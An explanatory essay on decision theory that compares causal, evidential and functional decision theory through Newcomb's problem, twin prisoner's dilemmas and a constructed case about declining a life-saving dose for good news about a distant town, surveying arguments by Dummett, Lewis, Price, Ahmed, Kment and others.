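# Whether an agent should give up causal impact for the sake of good it cannot cause

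## What an agent gives up when it acts for a good it cannot cause

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. In most choices, the agent considers what each act would cause and picks the one with the best results. An act's *causal impact* is the difference it makes to the world through its effects. A doctor who saves a dying patient by giving them the right drug has a causal impact of one life.

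A choice can also be tied to outcomes it does not cause. Suppose two people reason in exactly the same way and face the same decision in separate rooms. Neither can affect the other's choice, but each can tell from her own what the other's almost certainly is. Or suppose somebody carefully predicted yesterday what an agent will do today. The agent cannot change the prediction, but its act is good evidence of what the prediction was. This tie between a choice and an outcome the agent cannot cause is called *acausal influence*. It holds either because the choice is evidence for the outcome or because both depend on the same reasoning. The name is a little too strong, since many philosophers deny that there is any influence here.

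An agent may have to choose between causal impact and acausal influence. The act that would be good news about things the agent cannot affect may have worse effects than the alternative, so choosing it would mean giving up some good the agent could have caused. Philosophers have argued about such choices since 1969 and are no closer to agreement.

### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A treatment with a one-in-four chance of saving eight people has an expected value of two lives, so an agent that cares only about the number of lives saved should prefer it to a treatment that is certain to save one person.

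The probabilities have to be those that hold *if the agent does the act*. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather have had fun than studied, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to assume that studying doesn't affect whether she passes. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, and the outcomes have these values: 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun, and −2 for failing with fun. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

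In the student's case everyone agrees on what "if" means, because studying raises her chance of passing by causing her to know more. In other cases the word is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That result is evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but it doesn't affect the next toss. So whether the next toss is more likely to be heads "if" this one is depends on whether "if" refers to evidence or to causation. Decision theorists disagree about which sense an agent should use when it weighs its acts.

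### Newcomb's problem and the exact twins

The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle that raises this question, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as it can get.

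| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Somebody who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Somebody who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both with $1,000. If money is the only aim, this looks like a strong reason to take one box.

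But the predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. Whatever it contains, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sharpens the point by imagining a friend who helped fill the boxes, knows what is inside, and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, the friend will advise taking both. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so there seems to be no reason not to follow it. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers' wealth reflects the options they had, not the quality of their choice. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket didn't make them rich.

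Both lines of argument can seem unanswerable to the people who hold them. Nozick wrote, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that his friends and students split almost evenly and that each half thought the other was "just being silly". PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 reports that 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered chose two boxes, 31% chose one, and 31% gave some other answer. Among decision theorists, two-boxers had a much larger lead, 73% to 21%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey. Only 48 decision theorists answered, and majority opinion doesn't settle the question, but anyone who defends one-boxing should know that most of the experts disagree.

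The *prisoner's dilemma between exact twins* has the same structure but no predictor. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four sums in the table above, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The twins know that they reason alike, so they will almost surely make the same choice. Each twin is $1,000 better off defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up far poorer if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same problem.

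The twin does not have to be exact. A *correlated agent* is one that is more likely, on your evidence, to choose an option if you choose it, and the correlation can have any strength. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works with two suspects, each of whom has an 80% chance of doing what the other does. If both confess, each gets five years in prison; if both stay silent, each gets one year; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the silent one gets eight years. Going by the evidence, a suspect who stays silent should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and a suspect who confesses should expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Confessing still gives the shorter sentence whatever the partner does. Partners who think somewhat alike are realistic, though Newcomb's problem may be science fiction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and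 Belardinelli, 2023) adds that exact copies could be common among AI systems, whose code other parties can duplicate or inspect.

### Three decision theories

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act given which the world is best in expectation or, less formally, the act whose choice would be the best news. Followers of CDT take both boxes and defect against their twins, while followers of EDT take one box and cooperate.

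MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), set the two views side by side as formulas. For an act *A* with possible outcomes *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, the evidential expected value (EEV) and the causal expected value (CEV) are

EEV(*A*) = Σ P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) · V(*O*ᵢ)

CEV(*A*) = Σ P(*A* ⇒ *O*ᵢ) · V(*O*ᵢ)

V(*O*ᵢ) is the value of an outcome, and Σ means that the products are summed over all outcomes. P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does *A*, including everything the agent would learn about the world from that assumption. P(*A* ⇒ *O*ᵢ) is the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do *A*, then *O*ᵢ would occur". The value function is the same in both formulas. An evidentialist and a causalist can want the same things and agree on every fact about the boxes, but still choose differently because they weight the values by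 different probabilities.

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, and EEV uses these probabilities. CEV uses the probability that the box *would* be full if the agent took one box, and the probability that it would be full if the agent took both. These are the same number, *q*, because the choice does not affect the box's contents. One-boxing therefore has a CEV of $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing has a CEV $1,000 higher, whatever the value of *q*.

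Summaries of CDT in terms of "good effects" need one correction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brian Hedden and Christopher Hitchcock. The theory's guiding idea is to choose the option that would have a good outcome if one took it, and the outcome includes things the act did not produce. If an agent takes both boxes and finds a million dollars, the outcome is worth $1,001,000, and the formula counts all of it. The million cancels out only when the agent compares its options, because it would be there either way. The *difference* between the causal expected values of two acts therefore measures causal impact.

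*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's more recent proposal that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, it would be a mistake to imagine one showing 7336 and the other showing something else. An agent and her twin are like the two calculators, as are an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of how she thinks. *Logical dependence* is the relation between two choices that come out alike because they result from the same or similar reasoning. (Yudkowsky and Soares use "subjunctive dependence", a wider term that also covers ordinary causation.) A follower of FDT who imagines defecting has to imagine her twin defecting too, so she cooperates.

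FDT is closer to CDT than its verdicts suggest. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as CDT with two changes: the agent evaluates a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and it counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. The second change is hard to work with. If a procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it does so necessarily, just as a sum has only one answer, so to consider a different output the agent has to reason about what would follow if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for this, or for working out from observation which things depend logically on which. FDT therefore has no equivalent of the developed theory of causation that CDT can use.

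EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem and about the twins. They differ when a choice is evidence for something that does not depend on the agent's reasoning. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, for example, smoking is the wrong choice under the simplest reading of EDT but not under FDT. They also differ when the agent can already see the payoff. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, only a follower of FDT leaves the thousand dollars behind.

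### From boxes of money to a distant town

In the standard puzzles the agent wants money for itself, but in MacAskill and colleagues' *Moral Newcomb* case it wants to save lives. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Taking box B alone saves ten people or nobody, while taking both saves eleven or one. The case opens their argument that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is correct should usually side with EDT. It is also useful to someone without such doubts, because lives count in favor of each choice.

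In Moral Newcomb, one-boxing does not causally save the ten people cured by the doses in box B. An agent that takes only box B and finds ten doses there does cure ten people with them, which can make one-boxing seem like the act that saves them. But the agent would also have taken box B if it had taken both boxes.

The distant-town case, a variant constructed for this text, removes that feature. An agent has one dose of the cure and can use it to save one person. A reliable predictor has already sent ten doses to a distant town if and only if she predicted that the agent would decline the dose. The agent has no contact with the town and cannot affect it. Each dose that reaches a patient saves one life, and a dose the agent declines goes to waste. The agent cares about how many people live and counts every life the same, near or far.

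| | Ten doses went to the town | No doses went to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the dose | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take the dose | 11 lives | 1 life |

The numbers are the same as in Moral Newcomb, but the agent never handles any of the ten doses. Declining causes only the loss of one life. Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma already had a similar structure, since a prisoner who declines to inform on his partner gets no reward, and the partner receives the million dollars. Unlike Lewis's prisoners, who care about their own winnings, the agent here cares directly about the people in the town.

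MacAskill and colleagues do not say how reliable their predictor is. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is correct, and assume that it is the same whichever way the agent chooses. If the agent declines, there is a probability *p* that the predictor foresaw this and sent ten doses, and a probability 1 − *p* that she got it wrong and sent none. The evidential expected value of declining is

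10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*.

If the agent takes the dose, there is a probability *p* that the predictor foresaw this and sent nothing, which leaves the one life that the agent saves, and a probability 1 − *p* that she wrongly expected it to decline, in which case eleven people live. So taking is worth

1 × *p* + 11 × (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*.

Declining comes out ahead when 10*p* is greater than 11 − 10*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.55.

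| Reliability *p* | Declining (EEV) | Taking (EEV) | Lead for taking (CEV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

A predictor who does no better than a coin toss gives the agent no reason to decline, even under EDT. The threshold is only slightly higher, at *p* = 0.55. At that accuracy, the doses are in the town with a probability of 55% if the agent declines and 45% if it takes the dose. Across ten lives, that ten-point difference amounts to one expected life, the same as the one life at hand. At 0.99 the difference is 98 points, and the expected number of lives saved is 9.9 if the agent declines and 1.1 if it takes the dose.

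The last column is the same at every reliability. Under CDT, the agent starts with some probability *q* that the ten doses are already in the town, and it uses the same *q* for both acts because its choice doesn't affect the doses. Declining has a causal expected value of 10*q* and taking has 10*q* + 1, so taking is better by one life at every value of *q*, even when reliability is perfect.

FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. If she models the agent's reasoning, her prediction depends logically on the agent's decision procedure, and a follower of FDT declines for the same numerical reasons as a follower of EDT. If she instead relies on a bodily marker that correlates with a tendency to decline but does not depend on how the agent reasons, a follower of FDT takes the dose, no matter how accurate her past predictions have been.

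Both of the old arguments about Newcomb's problem apply here, and they are harder to dismiss when lives are at stake. Suppose a hundred agents decline the dose and a hundred take it, each with its own town and a predictor who is right 99 times in a hundred. Among those who decline, 99 towns get their ten doses, and 990 people live. Among those who take the dose, one town gets its doses by mistake and the agents save a hundred people themselves, for a total of 110. Now suppose an observer in one of the towns can see whether the doses have come and wants as many people as possible to live. Whatever she sees, she would want the agent to take the dose, because that saves the person dying in front of it and doesn't change whether the town has its doses.

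Is an agent that declines to save someone pursuing the saving of lives? The agent wants people to live, but it lets one person die whom it could have saved, and in return it gets good reason to believe that ten others are alive. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks the general question of whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between our act and something desirable is motive enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the causal view that a good decision aims at the good and not at signs of it. Leslie (1991) takes nearly the opposite view of a person with an exact double in another part of the universe. He thinks the person can ensure that a stone flies there by throwing one here. Although this is only "quasi-causing", he considers it as good as real causing for making sure that something gets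 done.

Even if declining counts as a way of saving lives, there is still the question of how much an agent should give up in this way. Suppose the agent has *k* doses instead of one, while the ten doses for the town and the 99% predictor stay the same. A follower of EDT will let *k* people die for the sake of the evidence as long as *k* is below 9.8, which is the ten lives multiplied by the 98-point shift in probability. A follower of CDT will not give up any doses. It is far from obvious that an agent willing to decline one dose should be as willing to decline nine.

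## Whether acting for a good one cannot cause counts as pursuing it

An agent that declines the dose in the distant-town case may describe itself as saving ten people. Many philosophers think this description is confused, but for different reasons. Some say that "pursuing" an end means trying to bring it about, and the agent knows that declining won't bring any doses to the town. Others say that an act's being good news is no reason to do it. Still others say that an agent can't do something in order to secure what it regards as already settled. These objections need separate answers, because the agent could be wrong about what "pursue" means and still have good reason to decline.

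### What it takes to pursue an end

In ordinary English, saving people means making a difference to whether they live. Declining makes no such difference to anybody in the town, so the agent isn't saving ten people, however reliable the predictor is. "Pursue" is a looser word. Someone who wants to keep a vow of silence pursues that aim by not speaking, and her silence doesn't cause her to keep the vow, because being silent is keeping it. So an act can serve an end without causing it. This doesn't help the agent much, though, because declining isn't part of what it is for ten strangers to survive.

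An example from Michael Dummett (1954), retold in Price and Liu's *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018), comes closer. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope does not contain a bill. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying "Click!" *in order that* the letter should not be a bill, even though somebody posted it the day before. Price and Liu add a cost of tuppence for each "Click!", so the man is tuppence better off keeping quiet, whatever the envelope contains. This turns the example into a Newcomb problem.

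Dummett first called the relation between the word and the envelope "quasi-causal". Ten years later he was willing to speak of backwards causation, and by the 1980s he thought the label didn't matter. Someone who asks whether it is reasonable to act with the motive that something should *have happened* wants to know, in Dummett's words, "Is there any sense in doing this thing?", and it is a cheat to answer with facts about the word "cause".

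This seems right as far as it goes, but "Click!" differs from the distant-town case in one way that matters. Dummett's man has no alternative explanation for his run of luck. The agent knows exactly why declining goes with doses in the town: the predictor studied the agent and acted on what she learned. That makes it less tempting to say that declining brings the doses there. (Dummett himself did not think that a predictor's involvement changed the verdict. He took one box.)

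Philosophers who write about reasons often use "promote" as a technical word for the relation between an act and an end it serves, and many analyse it in terms of probability. Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), holds that an act promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. Stephen Finlay instead compares doing the act with not doing it. Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo object that an act can promote an end without making it more likely. Suppose a nurse gives a patient his medicine, and a colleague would have given it if she hadn't. She seems to promote his recovery, though he would have been just as likely to recover without her. Behrends and DiPaolo also ask what kind of probability these definitions involve.

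In the distant-town case, whether declining promotes the survival of the ten depends on what it means to promote an end. If it means raising the end's evidential probability, declining promotes their survival about as strongly as any act could when the predictor is 99% reliable. If it means raising the causal probability, declining does not promote their survival at all.

The choice of baseline matters too. For this agent, doing nothing is the same as declining. On Schroeder's definition, declining can't make the doses more likely than doing nothing would, so it doesn't promote the survival of the ten even if the probabilities are evidential. The definition implies only that taking the dose makes their survival less likely. Finlay's comparison avoids this odd result. But neither definition can settle whether the agent should decline, since anyone who finds the causal reading of "more likely"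 natural will already think declining is pointless.

### Managing the news

The complaint about reasons is the one causal decision theorists make most often. An act can be auspicious, meaning that it would be good to learn that one was going to do it, without being effective. Gibbard and Harper's (1978) version of CDT, set out in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, ignores auspiciousness. They say a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act she considers, what would happen if she did it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that the answers should track how effectively the act produces each outcome. Causal decision theorists differ on the details, but James Joyce wrote in 1999 that their probabilities should all reflect the agent's judgements about "her ability to causally influence events in the world" (quoted in Price 2011, *Causation,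 Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*). Lewis called the alternative an irrational policy of managing the news.

In the distant-town case, at 99% reliability, declining leads by 8.8 expected lives under EDT. That lead is 9.8 lives' worth of good news about the town minus the one life the agent fails to save. If this complaint is right, the good news doesn't count, and declining loses by one life.

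Some causalists think an agent should consider some of the news that its acts carry. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, separates news that the world is already good from news about how much good the act could do. Suppose the agent can send its dose to either of two clinics, and a predictor has already stocked whichever clinic she expected it to choose. Choosing a clinic is then a sign that the clinic doesn't need the dose. Gallow thinks the agent should take that into account, because it bears on what the dose would achieve. In the distant-town case, declining the dose carries only the first kind of news, that the town is already well supplied. On the causalist's view, as Gallow describes it, an act is worth choosing for the valuable ends it promotes, not for those it indicates.

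EDT is more sensible than the phrase "managing the news" suggests. A follower of EDT would tell a patient who avoids bad news by leaving a hospital letter unopened that she has no more reason than before to think she is healthy. Some correlations also give an agent no useful evidence once it thinks them through. Price and Liu consider a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. People who give up smoking to lower their chance of having the gene will have it just as often as smokers do, and they will also lose the pleasure of smoking. Acting on the correlation works much better in the distant-town case, as the totals for a hundred agents of each kind showed.

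Causalists don't dispute those totals. Lewis accepted that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded" but thought this proved nothing. He admitted that they could consistently disagree, and he called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people act for the sake of good news. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), they had 38 students hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, then exercise and repeat the test. Before the second test, the students heard that people have one of two types of heart, one associated with a long life and the other with heart disease and an early death. Some heard that people with the healthy type can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. How long a student kept her arm in the water could not change her type of heart, but the students'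 times still tended to shift in the direction they believed was a sign of the healthy type. Only nine of the 38 said they had tried to do this. Most of those who denied trying concluded that they had the healthy type, while most of those who admitted it did not.

In a second experiment, students imagined that they supported one of two parties in an election where voting was a burden. Each party had four million supporters, and another four million voters were unaligned. Some students read a theory that the turnout of party supporters would decide the election, and others read a theory that the unaligned voters would decide it. A single vote had the same tiny causal impact under both theories, but a student's own vote was a sign that the deciding group would favor her party only under the first. Students who read the first theory were more willing to vote.

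Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer found a similar effect with a different task in *Self-Deception Requires Vagueness* (2010). Their participants tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They shifted their performance toward whatever suggested high intelligence, but only when the feedback was vague.

These findings show that people sometimes act as if good news were a reason to act, but they don't show that it is one. The cold-water experiment also shows why people distrust the practice. A student who admits to herself that she kept her arm in the water to get a healthy result can infer little about her heart from it, so she gets the good news only if she doesn't notice what she is doing. The agent in the distant-town case doesn't need to deceive itself. If the predictor is good at foreseeing deliberate choices, an agent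 that openly declines for the sake of the ten has just as much evidence that the doses are there. The voting experiment is the closer parallel, since a voter can say frankly that people like her tend to turn out together.

### Why only causes should count

If news can be reliable and involve no self-deception, the causalist needs to explain why it still isn't a reason to act. Price and Liu think any explanation she gives will face a dilemma. They ask whether it is rational to do *A* to get *B* because *A* causes *B*, or whether we count *A* as a cause of *B* because doing *A* would be a rational way to get *B*. They call the first view objectivist and the second subjectivist.

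An objectivist needs a test for causation that doesn't mention rational choice. She may say that causes never come after their effects. But then Dummett's man can ask why his choices should respect that rule when saying "Click!" has kept him free of bills for months. A subjectivist doesn't have this problem, because on her view the connection between causation and rational action is part of what causation is. But she can't tell the agent that declining is irrational *because* it doesn't cause the doses to be in the town. To know whether declining is a cause, she would first have to know whether it is a rational way of getting them there.

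Price and Liu prefer the subjectivist side. They explain causation from the point of view of an agent deciding what to do, which allows one-boxing to count as a cause of the million. CDT and EDT would then agree about Newcomb's problem.

A natural reply uses counterfactuals. Suppose the agent takes the dose and the town has no doses. The causalist says that if the agent had declined, the town would still have had none, and one more person would be dead. An evidentialist can answer that if the agent had declined, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent the doses. Ordinary usage favours the causalist here, as Dummett conceded in a similar case. But Price and Liu argue that the dilemma returns. If the causalist defends her counterfactual with a rule about time, we can ask why that rule should govern rational choice.

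Price expects experts to dismiss this view of causation as a verbal trick, complaining that "changing the labels isn't going to change irrational acts into rational acts". The complaint has some force. If one-boxing counts as causing the million because it is rational, the evidentialist still needs an independent argument that it is rational. Her argument is the track record, and Lewis thought the two sides were deadlocked on that point.

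The causalist also has an argument that doesn't depend on any rule about time. It resembles the appeal to an observer in the town, who would want the agent to take the dose whatever she saw. Kment's version for Newcomb's problem, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, replaces the observer with the agent's own better-informed self, to whom it seems reasonable to defer. This argument is probably the strongest reason for thinking that news about the town shouldn't count, since it needs no theory of causation.

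### Acts that change nothing

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) defends CDT without relying on predictors. If your computer works well but occasionally freezes, you know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby, you should leave it alone. The reasoning seems to need only the claims that leaving the computer alone won't affect how well it runs and that tinkering will probably make it run worse. Vassend argues that a follower of EDT can't accept both.

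Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the computer will run well this week, and a 0.5 probability if you tinker with it. In EDT, the natural way to express the claim that leaving it alone has no effect is to say that the probability given that you leave it alone is also 0.9. But the overall probability has to be an average of the probabilities for the two acts, weighted by how likely you are to do each. If *t* is the probability that you tinker, then

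0.9 = 0.5 × *t* + 0.9 × (1 − *t*) = 0.9 − 0.4*t*,

which is true only if *t* is zero. Vassend presents the result as a contradiction, but strictly it follows only if there is some chance that you will tinker. Someone who is certain to leave the computer alone can accept both claims. Most people who are still deciding are not certain.

CDT avoids the problem because it distinguishes the computer's undisturbed behaviour from its behaviour after an intervention. The 0.9 describes the computer when nobody interferes, so leaving it alone doesn't change that number.

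A follower of EDT can reply that leaving the computer alone *does* raise the probability that it runs well. If *t* is 0.25, the overall probability is 0.8, and it rises to 0.9 if she doesn't tinker. She still gets the right answer, since 0.9 is more than the 0.5 she would get by tinkering. Vassend rejects this reply because it requires her to treat an irrelevant act, such as going to see a film, as something that affects the computer. He adds that EDT and CDT hardly differ if she may build causal assumptions into her probabilities whenever she likes.

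The argument shows that EDT has one relation where ordinary thought has two, but not that EDT picks the wrong act. If the agent in the distant-town case is equally likely to decline or take the dose, the probability that the ten doses are in the town starts at 0.5, rises to 0.99 if it declines, and falls to 0.01 if it takes the dose. The patient's probability of survival also starts at 0.5 and moves to 0 or 1. As changes in conditional probability, these shifts are of the same kind. Saying that the agent affects the patient but not the town requires a further concept, whether or not that concept should guide the agent's choice.

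### Acting for what is already settled

By the time the agent chooses, the ten doses are either in the town or not. If they are there, declining is unnecessary, and if they aren't, declining won't send them. So it seems that nobody who understands the situation could decline *in order to* get them there. Dummett considered the same argument about his envelope, and answered that it doesn't follow that a bill is equally likely whether or not the man says "Click!". A causalist can accept this and still insist that deliberation is only about what is up to the agent.

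Exact copies are a harder case for her. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma are two copies of a deterministic computer program, running on identical inputs and so far apart that no signal can pass between them before both have chosen. Unless one of the machines breaks down, they will make the same choice. A copy that reasons "whatever the other one does, I'm better off defecting" is relying on outcomes that can't occur, because it can't defect while the other cooperates. Whether both cooperate or both defect depends on how the program deliberates. Defenders of control without causation conclude that each copy controls what the other does, although neither affects the other.

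They can add that this is not so different from the control a deterministic agent has over its own future. The past and the laws of nature already fix what it will do tomorrow. It can't change tomorrow from one thing into another, but it still makes sense for it to decide what to do. If an outcome being fixed ruled out deliberating about it, a deterministic agent could never deliberate about anything.

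A causalist will say that tomorrow depends causally on the agent's decision and the other copy's choice doesn't. That difference is real, but the causalist has moved from an argument about what is settled to the claim that only causal dependence matters, which repeats the complaint about reasons.

The case for control also weakens as the copies become less exact. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent may decline and the town have nothing, and then one person has died without benefiting anybody.

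Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, reaches a similar view of control from the theory of action. In *Mechanical Choices* (2020), he considers experiments that some take to show that unconscious brain activity causes both our intentions and our movements, so that the intentions themselves cause nothing. Sartorio's *Causalism Without Causation* (2023) simplifies one of Moore's examples. A man with a paralysed finger wants to set off a bomb. A machine will set it off as soon as it detects the brain activity that always comes before an intention to move the finger. The man knows this and forms the intention, and the bomb goes off. His intention didn't cause the explosion, since the earlier brain activity caused both the intention and the explosion. Moore holds that the man nevertheless controlled the explosion, because by choosing what to intend he controlled whether the earlier brain activity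 occurred. He argues in the same way for taking one box.

Sartorio agrees with Moore that agency doesn't always require causation, but she denies that we can control the past. In her view, we hold the man responsible only because his earlier intention to exploit the machine caused the explosion. Newcomb's problem would have the same structure if a player took a pill beforehand that would make her choose one box. Taking the pill would give her causal control over the million. When she later took one box, she would no longer have any control over what was in it.

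On Sartorio's account, an agent that committed itself to declining before the predictor studied it could claim to have caused the doses to reach the town, but one that first hears about the arrangement today could not. Moore's account doesn't clearly help the second agent either. He allows control over the past only where the choice *strongly necessitates* the earlier event, by something like natural law, and a choice may not meet that standard if the predictor is wrong once in a hundred times.

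### Ahmed's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which ignoring news about the past looks clearly foolish. In Kment's version, the agent must either raise its arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on *P*. *P* is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature, makes it inevitable that the agent keeps its arm down. The agent is certain that determinism is true and that it can't affect the past or the laws.

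| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2: keep the arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Taking Bet 1 amounts to betting that one isn't taking it. The agent can know before it chooses that it will lose $1 if it raises its arm, because *P* is then false, and win $1 if it keeps its arm down, because *P* is then true.

A follower of standard CDT takes Bet 1 anyway. Because *P* is about yesterday, the agent gives it some probability *q* and uses that number for both acts. The causal expected value of Bet 1 is 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1, and that of Bet 2 is *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10. Bet 1's value is $9 higher whatever *q* is. The calculation gives weight to winning $10, which the agent knows can't happen.

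The bet is also a problem for the argument from the better-informed self. An agent that knew *P* to be true would wish it could take Bet 1 and win $10, and an agent that knew *P* to be false would prefer to lose $1 rather than $10. The argument therefore implies that the agent should take Bet 1. But if *P* is true, the agent won't raise its arm, so there is no point in deferring to a self that would like to. In the distant-town case, by contrast, a 99% predictor can be wrong, so it's possible that the agent takes the dose and eleven people live. Someone could therefore reject Bet 1 and still take the dose.

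Kment proposes a compromise between EDT and CDT. He thinks an agent should assess each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision doesn't affect. This means the agent follows EDT on the assumption that those facts determine what it will do, follows CDT on the assumption that they don't, and averages the two assessments, weighted by how likely it thinks each assumption is. The agent is certain of determinism, so it takes Bet 2.

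Suppose that in the distant-town case the weights are the agent's credences, that *d* is its credence that unaffected facts determine its choice, and that the predictor is 99% reliable either way. Declining leads by 8.8 lives if unaffected facts determine the choice and trails by one life if they don't, so the agent should decline if 8.8*d* > 1 − *d*, that is, when *d* is above about 0.10. It's strange that whether to let a patient die should depend on one's views about determinism. Kment accepts that such views matter to how one should choose, and he has to give up the general rule that an agent should prefer whichever act is better in every state it can't affect.

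Other causalists have tried a narrower repair, changing how the theory handles counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, if the agent had raised its arm in a deterministic world, the past would have been almost exactly the same and the actual laws would have been slightly violated. Schwarz considers a version of CDT that counts only what an act would cause. This version avoids some of Ahmed's problems, but Schwarz describes another case in which it fails. Frank knows the true laws of nature and wants Tim to have accurate beliefs about them, and Tim will believe whatever Frank says. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied the laws, they would be false, so his denial would cause Tim to believe something true. According to this version of CDT, Frank should therefore deny what he knows.

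Adam Elga has turned these cases into a general dilemma, which Fusco (2023) sets out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. The agent is confident that a deterministic theory *D* gives the true laws. In one problem, it can bet on *D* by raising its hand or against *D* by not raising it, and betting on *D* seems right. In the other, a Newcomb problem, the agent gets a million if *H* is true, where *H* is a proposition about the past that, together with *D*, implies that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets an extra thousand if it doesn't raise its hand, so a causalist recommends not raising it.

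Elga proves that no single set of probabilities can support both choices. Let *a* be the probability that *D* and *H* are both true on the supposition that the agent raises its hand, and let *h* be the probability of *H* on the supposition that it doesn't. *D* and *H* can't both be true if the agent doesn't raise its hand, so the probabilities favour betting on *D* only if *a* is greater than *h*. But for them to favour the extra thousand, however small it is compared with the million, *H* must be no more likely if the agent raises its hand than if it doesn't, so *a* can't be greater than *h*.

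Fusco answers that the two problems don't have to start from the same probabilities. As an agent becomes more confident during deliberation that it will choose an act, it also becomes more confident that the laws and the past led to that act. A causalist may therefore end up with different probabilities in the two problems and be justified in both choices. If this works, it removes the inconsistency Elga found, but it doesn't give a causalist any new reason to think that news about the past is irrelevant.

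### The word and the reason

The objection is right about some of the words. An agent that declines the dose isn't saving the ten people in the town or bringing about their survival. If its end is to save people *itself*, declining doesn't serve that end. But if its end is that as many people as possible live, whoever or whatever saves them, the word "pursue" is too loose to settle whether declining counts as pursuing it. Someone can refuse to call it that, but the agent can accept the correction and still ask, as Dummett did, whether there is any sense in declining.

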